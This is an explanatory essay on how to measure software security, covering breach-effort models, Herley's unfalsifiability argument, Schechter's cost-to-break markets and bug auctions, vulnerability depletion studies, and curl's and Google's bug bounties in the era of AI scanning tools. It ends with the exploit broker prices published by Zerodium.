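Even if each attacker had a constant breach rate, the rate for a mixed population would fall over time, because the faster attackers get in first and those remaining are mostly slow. Suppose half of all attackers need one hour on average to break in and the other half need seven. The mean is four hours, but an attacker picked at random has a 1.6 per cent chance of not having broken in after 24 hours, more than six times the chance under a single constant rate with the same mean. Differences among computers have the same effect, which may account for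 part of Holm's result.

Breaches are also not independent of one another. Nine students broke into the Chalmers workstations in the same way, which is evidence of one flaw rather than nine. Littlewood and colleagues therefore counted only the first breach through each vulnerability, because later ones may need very little effort. Attackers who have read the same manuals also tend to try the same things. If attackers were independent and had the same constant breach rate λ, the chance of no breach would depend only on their total effort, exp(−λ(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)), and a thousand people working for an hour would be as dangerous as one person working for a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues doubted this, and Roche's attack on the YubiKey supports their doubt. He needed years of accumulated knowledge of one library, which no number of separate one-hour attempts would have replaced.

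A system that nobody has breached gives little evidence about its mean effort to breach. If an assessor initially treats all breach rates as equally likely, and attackers then spend e hours without success, the constant-rate model gives a probability of e/(e + t) that the system will survive another t hours. After 1,000 hours without a breach, the chance of surviving the next 1,000 is one half. A 99 per cent chance would require 99,000 hours without a breach, or roughly fifty years of full-time work by one person. The calculation also assumes that future attackers will resemble past ones and that the hours were independent, but the hours spent on repeated evaluations of Infineon's library probably were not independent.

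### Herley on claims that nobody can refute

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, describes a more general problem with evidence of this kind. A breach can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a successful attack may still come. A claim that a system is insecure therefore cannot be proved wrong.

The same asymmetry affects security advice. Refuting the claim that a password must have more than six characters to be secure would require finding a shorter one that is secure, but nobody can observe that a password is secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that does not refute the rule. A single successful guess would refute the claim that forty random characters are enough. New attacks can therefore justify adding precautions, but no observation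 can justify dropping one. As a result, precautions accumulate, and defenders have no systematic way to rank them.

Formal proofs don't remove the problem, because they rest on assumptions about what attackers cannot do. A successful attack can refute those assumptions, as happened with SIKE. Proofs that a precaution is necessary also rest on assumptions about what attackers can do, and no observation would show that these are wrong.

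A reader commenting on Schneier (2016), *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, objected that security is a matter of degree, so one has to ask whether a system is insecure against a neighbour or against the NSA. Herley had anticipated this objection and argues that claims of improved security are just as hard to refute. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) is more hopeful. Drawing on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, it proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. This works for claims that a defence is sufficient, which Herley agrees can be refuted, but it gives no way to discover that a precaution is unnecessary.

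Measuring effort offers a partial answer. Herley argues that a claim that something will happen can be refuted only if it specifies an interval, and a claim about effort can specify one. The claim "Students like these will break into this network within 40 hours of work" is false if they fail. An experimenter could also remove one precaution, give a similar group the same 40 hours, and see whether they break in any sooner. If they don't, the owner has some evidence that the precaution does little against such attackers. But the result applies only to people with those skills and the methods they knew at the time, so it would not prove an owner wrong to keep the precaution if he fears an intelligence agency.

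## Cost to break defined as a market price

Olovsson and colleagues could not combine their students' hours, computer time and waiting into one figure. A price can do this, because people who look for flaws can weigh their own time, skill and equipment when deciding whether a reward is worth the trouble. In 2002 Stuart Schechter, a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed that software companies pay anyone who could break their products and use the price as a measure of security.

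### The definition and its two bounds

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defines a system's cost to break as the "lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in that system." The most efficient attacker therefore determines the cost to break. If most experts would need $50,000 to break a product but one person could do it for $2,000, the cost to break is $2,000. The expected cost includes failed searches, so someone who spends $1,000 on each search and succeeds one time in five pays $5,000 per flaw on average.

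Schechter was responding to a commercial problem. Buyers could not tell which of two complex products was more secure, so makers gained little by improving security. Some competed by adding security features, but rivals soon copied these, and building them took time away from testing. After Oracle advertised its products as "unbreakable", people reported new vulnerabilities in them.

A company can put an upper bound on a rival product's cost to break by offering a reward for the first working exploit. Schechter argues that if a tester sells one for $100, a criminal could have bought it from the same tester at that price, so the cost to break is at most $100. The company doesn't need the rival's permission, but it needs a trusted third party to confirm the purchase without revealing the flaw. The bound holds only until the rival fixes the flaw, and revealing it would let the rival do so at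 the company's expense.

The company puts a lower bound on its own product's cost to break by offering a standing reward for every new vulnerability and repairing each one. Anyone who can find a flaw for less than the reward can profit by reporting it. Once the reports stop, the company claims that breaking its product costs at least as much as the reward. If it offers $250 for flaws in its own product and can buy one in the rival's for $100, it can advertise that its product is harder to break.

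An exploit that someone has sold is evidence for the upper bound on the cost to break a system, but the lower bound depends on an absence of reports, which is much harder to interpret.

### The RSA factoring prizes

Schechter's early example came from cryptography. RSA Security published a list of large numbers and offered prizes for factoring them. *RSA Security announces new Factoring Challenges* (Trei, 2001), an employee's announcement, lists prizes from $10,000 for a 576-bit number to $200,000 for a 2048-bit one. Schechter thought the $200,000 reward put a reassuring lower bound on the cost of breaking RSA and may have helped persuade the industry to adopt RSA.

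The bound was very loose. If an hour on one processor core costs a cent, $200,000 buys about 2,300 core-years, less than Boudot and colleagues needed to factor an 829-bit number. At the same price, their result implies that factoring a 2048-bit number would cost some 260 billion times the prize, so the prize would have gone unclaimed even if the key had been a billion times easier to break. The unclaimed prize was also weak evidence that nobody had a secret shortcut, since anyone who could factor 2048-bit numbers cheaply would have had far more profitable uses for the method.

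The prizes also had little influence on what people chose to factor. In May 2005, researchers factored a 200-digit number that carried no prize, while a 193-digit number with a $20,000 prize was still open (MathWorld, 2005). The unclaimed prize therefore did not show that 193 digits was out of reach. RSA Security later ended the challenge because, it said, the industry had a "considerably more advanced understanding" of how strong common algorithms were (Scientific American, *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*). Researchers kept factoring numbers from the list without the prizes.

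### A reward that rises until somebody claims it

A company that offers a fixed reward far above the true cost overpays for every flaw. Schechter proposes starting low, raising the reward until somebody reports a vulnerability, and then resetting it. The price of the most recent finds is an estimate of the cost to break. His companion paper, *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002), treats the market price of finding, demonstrating and reporting a defect as the measure of a product's quality.

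Ozment (2004) pointed out in *Bug Auctions* that this is a reverse Dutch auction. In an ordinary Dutch auction, the seller starts with a high price and lowers it until a buyer accepts. Here a single buyer starts with a low price and raises it until a seller accepts. Suppose Alice can find a flaw for $2,000 and Bob can find it for $5,000. Alice gains by waiting after the reward passes $2,000, but after $5,000 Bob may claim it first. The price should therefore fall between the lowest and second-lowest costs.

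If only one person can find the flaw, no competitor forces him to report it early. A reward for the flaw that Roche found in Infineon's chips could have risen far above his costs before anybody else claimed it. The method therefore works less well the fewer people there are who could find the flaw. It also assumes that different people tend to find the same flaws. In his dissertation, Ozment reports strong anecdotal evidence that they do. If flaws were so numerous and scattered that two testers hardly ever found the same one, neither would have any reason to hurry.

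Ozment illustrates the auction with an imaginary company that starts at $100. Testers report several defects over two months, and then two weeks without a report bring the reward to $436. After releasing the product, the company starts again at $250. A silence of 32 days raises the reward to $1,018, which the company advertises to customers. (Ozment gives the rate of increase as $1 a day, but his totals assume $1 an hour.)

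The company can also predict its spending. If the reward starts at R₀ and rises at a rate r, and testers report v flaws in time t, the company pays at most

rt + vR₀.

A reward that starts at $100, grows by $1 an hour and resets after each report would cost $8,760 + $2,000 = $10,760 over a year with 20 reports. A fixed reward of $1,000 would cost $20,000 for the same reports.

Ozment considers the case for the auction clearer before a product's release than after it. Panton (2013), in *Strengthening DoD Cyber Security with the Vulnerability Market*, recommended it to the US Department of Defense for use before a new system goes into service, because repairs cost more afterwards. After release, customers use the product in settings the testers never tried, and a burst of new reports can make a standing reward expensive and hurt the company's reputation. A rival that runs no auction can boast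 that nobody has reported flaws in its product, which may persuade customers who judge security by counting patches.

### When no reports come in

The advertised $1,018 rose by $24 a day whether or not anyone was examining the product. For the figure to be a lower bound on the cost to break, capable people must know about the offer and think it worth their time. Ozment notes that the company cannot tell how many testers are working. Each tester has to learn the product before finding anything, which discourages newcomers. He suggests a high opening reward, public credit for finders, and lower fees for testers who register in advance. Registration would also give the company a rough count of testers.

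That count matters a great deal. Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that its product contains an easy flaw, one that a competent tester would find half the time. If ten testers search independently and report nothing, the probability of an easy flaw falls from one half to about 0.1 per cent. If the company receives no reports but thinks it equally likely that ten testers searched or that nobody did, the probability falls only to about one third.

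Testers must also prefer the reward to other offers. Schechter argues that anyone who buys a flaw from a tester could also report it and collect the reward, so traded flaws should eventually reach the company. Ozment accepts this except for flaws that the finder would rather exploit himself and flaws worth more on the black market than the reward. Suppose a flaw costs $5,000 to find, the company offers $10,000 and an exploit broker offers $50,000. The finder sells to the broker, who keeps the flaw secret, and the company wrongly concludes that breaking its product costs at least $10,000.

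A tester can sell the same flaw twice, first to the company and then to criminals who use it before the patch comes out. Schechter thought fear of the criminals would prevent this. Ozment thought Schechter had dismissed the problem too easily, and that a reward could make a product less secure for a while by encouraging people to find flaws. He proposed withholding part of the reward if attacks appear before the patch, which helps only if the withheld part is worth more than the second sale.

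Even honest and capable testers may stay away when finding a flaw costs less than the reward. Suppose a search costs $5,000 and succeeds half the time, so finding a flaw costs $10,000 on average. Testers who expect to be beaten to half the flaws they find need a reward of more than $20,000 to expect a profit. If all testers think this way, a reward of $15,000 produces no reports, although an attacker could break the product for $10,000 on average. Ozment would keep the number of testers secret so that they can't collude to hold out for a higher price, but this also makes it harder to reassure testers who overestimate the competition.

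The remaining assumption is that a tester and an attacker face the same costs. An attacker risks prison and has to turn the break-in into money, which makes attacking more expensive than reporting a flaw. But some attackers have cheaper routes, such as stealing the source code or bribing an engineer, while most companies would give outside testers only the finished program. The upper bound has similar problems. A tester who sells an exploit to a respectable company might refuse to sell it to a criminal. A user who stumbles on a flaw may take $100 for it even if a deliberate search would have cost thousands, and a popular product has more users who might do so. So a purchase at $100 does not prove that the expected cost of finding a flaw is that low.

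A company does not necessarily set its reward according to how hard its product is to break. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, an analysis published in *Management Science*, identifies situations in which a firm should lower its reward as more people take part.

### Spreading the cost over many victims

Schechter reasons that a system that costs at least $1,000 to break might be strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, provided the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. A thief usually can spread the cost when the software is widely used, because many organisations run the same program and one exploit may work against all of them.

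Let F be the fixed cost of finding a vulnerability and writing the exploit, m the cost of using it on each victim, and v the gain from each victim. An attack on n victims pays when

n(v − m) > F.

With a gain of $100 per victim, the attacker needs the following numbers of victims to make a profit.

| Fixed cost F | Cost per victim m | Victims needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0 | 11 |
| $1,000 | $90 | 101 |
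| $100,000 | $0 | 1,001 |
| $100,000 | $90 | 10,001 |
| any | $100 or more | no number is enough |

Suppose a million computers run the product and an attacker gains $100 from each. If each victim costs nothing extra to attack, the attack is profitable unless the fixed cost F is at least $100 million. If each victim costs $90, an F of $10 million is enough to remove the profit, and at $100 per victim the attack is unprofitable at any scale. For a widely used product, making each repetition more expensive can therefore protect customers better than making the flaw harder to find.

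The cost to break is the cost of discovery plus one use, F + m, so it doesn't show this difference. A product with F = $1,000 and m = $0 and another with F = $910 and m = $90 both have a cost to break of $1,000. If each victim yields $100, the first is worth attacking with at least 11 victims and the second with at least 92. If each victim yields $80, the second is never worth attacking because each use costs $90. ENISA's smartcard table keeps this information by scoring identification and exploitation separately.

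Ozment similarly concludes that an unclaimed reward shows a product is safe only for information worth no more than the reward in total, across all customers and installations. If a product has a million customers, his imaginary company's $1,018 reward covers about a tenth of a cent of information for each. He concedes that the information in widely used products will almost always be worth more than the reward. But he adds that thieves have trouble turning access into money, so the reward may still be their best offer, and that its main use is to compare products.

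### Thieves who strike in turn or all at once

The inequality treats the number of victims as given, but a thief may have to stop when somebody discovers his method. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, model a "serial" thief who uses an unreported flaw on one organisation after another. Suppose each theft succeeds with probability s and yields v. It leads to conviction with probability c and a punishment equivalent to a fine of f, and it exposes the flaw, which the defenders then patch, with probability d. The thief earns sv − cf per theft on average. The exploit survives each theft with probability 1 − d, so he can expect 1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … = 1/d thefts, and the exploit is worth

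E = (sv − cf)/d.

A thief can use an exploit to attempt thefts worth $10,000 each. Each attempt has an 80 per cent chance of success, a 1 per cent risk of a $100,000 penalty and a 5 per cent chance of exposing the flaw. The thief expects to make $7,000 per attempt over an average of 20 attempts, so he would pay up to $140,000 for the exploit. A firm that compared only its own possible loss of $10,000 with a cost to break of $100,000 would wrongly think itself safe.

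Doubling the chance of exposure to 10 per cent halves the exploit's value to $70,000. Halving the success rate cuts it to $60,000, because the risk of punishment stays the same. Either change would deter this thief without making the flaw more expensive to find. The formula assumes that a flaw, once discovered, is patched everywhere and stops earning money. Schechter and Smith cite a study showing that users were slow to patch a serious flaw in the Apache web server, so a real exploit may be worth more than the formula gives.

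A "parallel" thief automates the attack and hits many organisations before anyone can write a patch. Each extra victim adds loot v but also raises the chance of being detected and losing everything by r. The expected takings from n victims are therefore nv(1 − rn), which is largest at n = 1/(2r). If v = $100 and r = 1 in 10,000, the thief should attack 5,000 victims and can expect to take $250,000. If r = 1 in 1,000, the best number is 500 victims and the expected takings fall to $25,000, so a thief who spent $100,000 finding the flaw would lose money.

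This protection weakens when all the victims use the same packaged defenses. An exploit that evades them once will probably evade them everywhere, so extra victims add hardly any risk for the attacker. Schechter and Smith therefore recommend varied, customized defenses and sharing information about attacks.

Comparing the loot directly with the cost to break is reasonable for insiders, because a typical insider commits one crime against one target, but an insider's cost is much lower than an outsider's. Competitors also care mostly about one target, and may look for mistakes in how it has configured and connected its systems. The price of a flaw in any single product would not reflect those mistakes. Terrorists can spread costs over many victims, as thieves do, but they gain from the damage itself and may fear punishment less, so v includes more than money.

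### Vulnerabilities as a kind of pollution

An organisation that reports how a thief got in mainly helps the thief's next victims, and one that leaves its computers insecure may harm others. Economists call these effects on others externalities. Camp and Wolfram (2004), in *Pricing Security*, argue that markets left to themselves will therefore provide too little security, and propose a market in "vulnerability credits". *Information Security Economics* compares their scheme to carbon trading. Someone who connects an insecure PC to the Internet does not bear all the resulting harm, just as someone who burns coal does not bear all the harm from the smoke.

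Camp and Wolfram first presented the idea in 2000, and according to Schechter, they proposed measuring the cost to break by economic means. But he doubted that their proposed credits would work. The harm a flaw does depends on the machine, its network connection and its data, so regulators would struggle to price the flaw before anyone had found it. Camp and Wolfram suggested using the machine's processing power as a guide, but Schechter thought bandwidth or stored information might matter more. He also expected people to reject government penalties for failing to secure their home computers, and thought companies could create a market for vulnerabilities without the government.

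Credits would charge for the harm that an insecure machine may do to others, while the cost to break measures how hard the machine is to attack. *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005), a poster that Schechter co-wrote, distinguishes the two. It calls the expected cost of finding a flaw "security strength" and treats risk as also depending on the number of adversaries and what they stand to gain.

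Camp, in *The State of Economics of Information Security*, later wrote that the buyers in this market were mostly security firms rather than software makers. These firms had an incentive to leak the flaws they bought once their own customers were protected, because a leak would show how valuable their service was. She thought the best arrangement would be a single buyer that shared what it bought with everyone, which suggested a role for government. Schechter had hoped to do without such a public body.

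## Bug bounties and discovery rates as evidence of security

Schechter proposed raising a reward until somebody claimed it. Most companies instead publish a price list and wait for reports. The security firm Sophos has received 7,091 submissions since it opened its public bug bounty in December 2017 and has paid $599,695 for 1,343 of them, according to its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. A customer could take the 1,343 paid reports as a sign that Sophos's products are insecure, or that many people have searched them and Sophos has fixed what they found.

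### What moves the count

The number of reports that a vendor receives in a month is roughly

reports = F × h × e × r.

The expected number of bug reports a month is F × e × h × r, where F is the number of flaws still in the product, e is the number of hours people spend searching each month, h is the chance that an hour of searching finds any given flaw, and r is the share of finders who tell the vendor. Suppose a product has 200 flaws, people search for 2,000 hours a month, each hour has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding any given flaw, and half of finders report what they find. The vendor should expect two reports a month. If reports rise to six, the number of flaws may have tripled, or three times as many people may be looking.

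Repair speed also affects the count. Each repair lowers F, and each new feature may raise it. The longer a flaw stays open, the more people can find it, so a slow vendor receives more duplicate reports and gives attackers more time.

Search effort is usually hard to observe. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked for diminishing returns in 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Apache Tomcat. Fixes should become rarer as flaws run out. But for Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes, so a year with few fixes might mean only that fewer people were working on security.

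Payout size is also a poor guide to difficulty, because vendors usually pay according to the harm a flaw could do. A minor flaw that took a month to find may earn much less than a serious one found in an afternoon. Sophos offered up to $80,000 in 2025, but its largest payment for any of its three main products was $8,000. As evidence of security, the unclaimed $80,000 has the same weakness as Schechter's lower bound, since Sophos knows that about 420 researchers took part but not how hard each one looked.

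A payout doesn't prove that the vendor learned of the flaw before attackers did, either. In 2022 Sophos paid $20,000 for a zero-day in one of its products and later found that attackers had been exploiting it before the report arrived. The finder claimed to be in Japan, but his device's address was in China, and the pattern of victims suggested an attacker serving Chinese foreign policy. Sophos doesn't have enough evidence to connect the finder with the attacks. If they were connected, somebody collected the bounty after using the flaw, which is similar to the double sale that worried Ozment.

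### Does fixing flaws use them up?

If a product has only a few flaws, fixing each one makes the next harder to find, for attackers and everyone else. Researchers call this depletion. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, a vendor can fix a hundred without noticeably lengthening an attacker's search, so a long list of paid bounties is not evidence that security has improved.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued that the evidence for depletion was weak. He took published flaws from a US government index and counted how many people had found in each quarter after the release of four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. With depletion, the counts should fall along a curve such as

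rate = N b e^(−bt),

where N is the number of flaws at release and b is the rate at which people find each one. The counts sloped slightly downwards for three of the systems and upwards for Windows NT, but none of the trends was statistically significant. He then grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, and only those from 1999 showed a significant decline. Even when he pooled 1,391 flaws in a way that exaggerated depletion, the shortest half-life he could get was about 2.5 years.

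His question had a practical purpose. When a vendor publishes a repair, attackers learn about the flaw, and many owners are slow to install the repair. Let C_pub be the cost of the break-ins that follow, C_priv the extra cost if attackers find the flaw first and use it secretly, and p the chance that they would have found it. Publishing then reduces the expected cost of break-ins only if

p (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

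If secret use does a quarter as much harm as public use, p has to be above 80 per cent. If the supply of flaws is endless, p is close to zero, and rewarding people for reports would do more harm than good. Rescorla limited this argument to routine discoveries of familiar kinds of flaw. He thought research on new kinds, or on finding flaws automatically, might well be worthwhile.

The absence of a significant trend is not strong evidence that there was no trend, because the four systems had only 39 to 111 flaws each and the data were noisy. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, pointed out that the index often listed only the versions a finder had tested and could have dates wrong by months. He collected better data for OpenBSD 2.2, an operating system whose developers were known for auditing their code, and chose it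 because it seemed likely to show depletion. For each flaw, he traced when the faulty code was written and when it was repaired.

Over thirty months, people found 39 flaws that dated back to that release. Ozment tried ten statistical models on the monthly counts. Two fitted acceptably, and both implied that the supply of flaws was running out, with about 11 left under the first model and about 4 under the second. The second model's upper limit was 18 flaws left, which would mean searchers had found only two thirds of the total. He conceded that models in which the supply doesn't run out might fit the same data.

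Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, followed with a larger study of fifteen versions of OpenBSD over 7.5 years. They found that 62 per cent of the reported flaws were already there when the study began, as were 61 per cent of the lines of code in the latest version. They reported strong statistical evidence that reports of flaws in this old code decreased over time, though the decline started later and was slower than Ozment had first estimated. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added Firefox from 2011 to 2020. They found that both products became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

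The longer studies are better evidence than Rescorla's, and they make it quite plausible that flaws slowly run out in code that stays unchanged for years. But they share a problem he admitted. He could measure search effort only by the number of flaws people found, which was what he was trying to explain. Ozment's data also lacked a separate measure of effort. If people lose interest in old code, reports about it will fall even when plenty of flaws remain.

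A vendor can reduce this problem a little by looking at what kinds of flaws people report. Sophos observes that flaws in its firewall have become harder to exploit and more often need to be combined with others, and takes this as a sign that its basic defences have improved. This is the vendor's own account, but it's more informative than a total count of flaws, because more searching alone should turn up more easy flaws as well as hard ones.

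### How often two people find the same flaw

If flaws are scarce, people should often find the same ones. When Rescorla's paper came out, a reader objected on a mailing list that other people very often found the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) answered that rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough.

Ozment looked for evidence of independent discovery in Microsoft's security bulletins, where the company sometimes credits more than one finder. He could confirm that two or three people had independently found 14 of the 182 flaws credited to outsiders from 2002 to 2004, or 7.7 per cent. This is probably an undercount, because Microsoft may not have credited every finder, and a second report could appear only if it arrived before the patch, which usually took less than three months.

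Ozment's percentage is surprisingly close to what Rescorla's estimate for the fastest depletion implies. If flaws have a half-life of 2.5 years, the chance that somebody finds a particular one in any three months is 1 − 2^(−0.25/2.5), or about 7 per cent. With no depletion, the chance would be close to zero. But the rediscovery rate among reported flaws is weak evidence about the others. Rescorla allowed that a few flaws might be obvious enough for several people to find, alongside a large stock that searching hardly reduces, and Microsoft's bulletins are consistent with that too.

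Ozment argues that different searchers can find the same flaws because they use similar tools and concentrate on the small parts of a product that matter most for security. The discovery of a new type of flaw also leads others to look for more examples of it. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in software for handling images. In later work, Ozment criticised most models of vulnerability discovery as theoretically unsound, particularly because they assume that each find is independent of the others.

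### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

Researchers can estimate how many flaws remain from how many of the same flaws separate searches find. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose two teams search the same program independently. The first finds 40 flaws and the second finds 30, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 per cent. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 30 flaws are 30 per cent of the total, so the program has about

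40 × 30 / 12 = 100 flaws.

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, which leaves about 42 that neither has found.

The estimate is rough even when its assumptions hold. If there are 100 flaws, chance will often move the overlap by two or three. An overlap of 9 would give an estimate of 133 flaws, and an overlap of 15 would give 80.

Dependence between the searches is a more serious problem. Suppose the program does have 100 flaws, but 20 are so obvious that both teams find them. The first team also finds 20 of the other 80 at random, and the second finds 10. The teams still report 40 and 30 flaws, but they now share about 22.5 on average instead of 12. The formula gives a total of 53, so the teams conclude that about 6 flaws remain when more than 50 do.

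If the second team is k times as likely to find a flaw that the first team found as it is to find a typical flaw, the formula gives about N/k instead of the true number N. In this example k is about 1.9. The formula also leaves out flaws that neither team's methods can detect. Adding 200 more such flaws to the program would leave the overlap at 12 and the estimate at 100.

Linked searches can also make the estimate too high. If the teams divide the code between them and overlap only when they search outside their own parts, they might share 3 flaws, and the formula would give 400. Positive dependence seems more likely in most real programmes, for the reasons Ozment listed, so the usual mistake will be to underestimate how many flaws remain, which is also the more dangerous mistake.

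AI tools are likely to make searchers' findings less independent, since many searchers now give the same code to the same few models. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, an open-source program and library for transferring data with about thirty billion installations. He reports on his blog (daniel.haxx.se, *Category Archives*) that AI tools find more flaws than older tools did, but always of familiar kinds. He also describes an "army of AI-using researchers" who look for similar mistakes as soon as curl publishes a fix. Ten such people finding the same flaw is much weaker evidence that few flaws remain than ten people finding it with different methods.

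### curl with and without rewards

curl started paying rewards in April 2019. Five and a half years later it had received 477 reports, according to a post in the *Tag Archives* of daniel.haxx.se, and had confirmed 73 of them as vulnerabilities. It had paid about $500 for a flaw of low severity, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one.

The 69 rewards went to 27 people. Harry Sintonen earned 25 of them, and the top five people earned 44. If Sintonen had lost interest in curl, the number of rewards might have been a third lower with the same code. A programme also needs new hunters, because someone who has been over the code many times has already reported most of what his methods can find, and a newcomer may bring different methods. Stenberg notes that successful finders often test parts of the code that curl's own automated tests cover less well, or look for gaps in earlier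 fixes.

In 2025 the share of genuine reports fell sharply. Many of the bad ones were what Stenberg calls "AI slop", long and plausible descriptions of flaws that did not exist. Each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven volunteers, sometimes for hours. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) announced in January that the rewards would stop at the end of the month. By then they had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost more than $100,000.

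| Period | Rewards | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | yes | 477 in all | 15 per cent |
| 2025 | yes | about two a week | under 5 per cent |
| Spring 2026 | no | about double the 2025 rate | 15–16 per cent |

Heise's *Due to AI* reports Stenberg's figures for spring 2026. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were guessing in the hope of payment, but AI tools also improved in those months, and nobody can separate the two effects. It is clearer that the good reports didn't depend on the rewards, since more of them came in after the rewards ended.

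By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with an average of about twelve a year in recent years, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The code can hardly have become almost seven times worse in a year, so most of the increase must come from more effective searching. Comparing curl with a rival by counting published vulnerabilities would therefore have been misleading in 2026, unless the rival had received as much scrutiny.

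There are some signs that curl is running out of easily found bugs. Over eight to ten months, three AI tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, perhaps a dozen of them for vulnerabilities. In May somebody ran Anthropic's Mythos model on curl's code. It found about twenty bugs and reported five vulnerabilities, but the curl team confirmed only one, of low severity. Stenberg said the list was shorter because the earlier tools had easier bugs to find.

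However, the report on that scan also stated that it had covered curl's HTTP/2 code and found no memory-safety flaws. In September, Luna Tong at Anthropic used a newer Anthropic scanning service and reported a memory-safety flaw in the HTTP/2 upload code. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own program on the user's machine. curl rated it high severity, the first flaw to get that rating since 2023. Unless somebody introduced it after May, the earlier scan had missed it.

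The way curl handles reports may also have affected its numbers. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July, to let its maintainers rest, and reopened on 3 August. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (Stenberg, 2026) records that curl then fixed nine vulnerabilities in its 2 September release and 22 in its 14 October release. Stenberg had expected a backlog and more duplicates than usual after the break, so part of that increase may come from the pause.

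curl has also become stricter about what counts. In November, the Anthropic service sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and rejected the other four. Some of the 36 might have counted as low-severity vulnerabilities a year earlier, because the team had been raising the bar for that rating.

Since 26 October, curl has also asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. More people can now help to assess and repair these flaws, but attackers learn of them slightly sooner. Curl will also no longer learn how often people find the same one independently, because anyone who can see a public report has no reason to report that flaw again.

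### Paying less for easy flaws and more for hard ones

The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies support, had paid for curl's rewards. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the fund had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80 per cent of it for finding flaws and 20 per cent for helping to repair them. The fund stopped accepting submissions at the end of March 2026. HackerOne, which hosts the programme, explained that AI had made it possible to find flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. Node.js, a widely used platform for web software, still accepts reports but no longer pays for them. Nextcloud, another HackerOne client, also suspended its payments.

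These decisions had different causes. Nextcloud complained of illegitimate reports, as curl had, while the Internet Bug Bounty had more findings than projects could fix. Neither program now offers a bounty price that could serve as evidence of security, and a year without reports would be harder to interpret because people who search for bugs for money may have gone elsewhere.

Google kept its bounties but changed the rewards. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports a new base reward of $500 for a memory-safety flaw in the Chrome browser, with more for flaws that are easier to reach or exploit. Some Chrome rewards are now a tenth of what they were, though a full chain against Chrome can still earn up to $250,000. The top Android reward rose from $1 million to $1.5 million, for an attack that takes over the security chip in a Pixel phone without any action by the user and survives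 a restart. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* adds that Google is giving priority to kinds of flaw that are difficult for automated tools.

The cut in Chrome rewards is probably reasonable evidence that somebody can now find ordinary flaws cheaply. If genuine reports keep arriving at $500, at least some people can find flaws for less than that. But Google set the price, and may have lowered it partly to reduce the number of reports its staff had to read. Fewer reports at the lower price would not show that the easy flaws were gone.

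The higher Android prize shows how much Google is willing to pay, which depends on both how hard such an attack is and how much damage it could do. If nobody claims the prize, that will be somewhat stronger evidence of security than when it was $1 million, though the reservations about any unclaimed reward still apply.

Google paid a record $17.1 million in bug bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, even though many individual payments would be smaller. The total depends on how many flaws there are, how many people search for them, and the reward amounts, which Google can change at any time, so a rise doesn't show whether Google's products became easier or harder to break.

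## Exploit broker prices as evidence of security

Exploit brokers offer several times as much as Google for a full exploit chain against an Android phone, and some publish what they will pay. People often treat these prices as a measure of how secure a phone is.

### How a broker buys and sells

The founders of the French exploit seller Vupen set up the broker Zerodium in 2015. It sold subscriptions, mostly to intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* (Paganini, 2015) reports that customers paid at least $500,000 a year. Researchers who sold Zerodium an exploit could not sell it to anyone else or tell the vendor about it, because a patch would protect the people Zerodium's customers wanted to spy on.

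Neither the buyer nor the seller of an exploit can easily check that the other is honest. Tsyrklevich (2015) studied the leaked dealings of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company that bought exploits. Buyers typically paid only after they had received and tested an exploit, so sellers had to trust them to pay. A buyer with exclusive rights had to trust the seller not to resell the exploit.

Other brokers act as agents and take a commission. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation by AI research agents, lists one former broker's commission as 17 per cent from companies and 15 per cent from governments. It draws on court records, leaks and press reports, but some of its figures conflict with other accounts.

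A broker's price list gives the most it will pay for each kind of exploit. The highest prices are for "zero-click" chains, which need no action by the phone's user. A "one-click" chain needs the user to do something, such as open a link. Brokers also pay more for persistence, meaning the attacker keeps control after the phone restarts.

### Published prices from 2015 to 2026

Zerodium published its price list in November 2015, although its chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, joked that the first rule of the business was never to discuss prices publicly. The company offered up to $50,000 for an attack through the Internet Explorer or Safari browser, $80,000 for Chrome and $100,000 for an Android phone. For the iPhone, Paganini gives $150,000 but the compilation gives $500,000.

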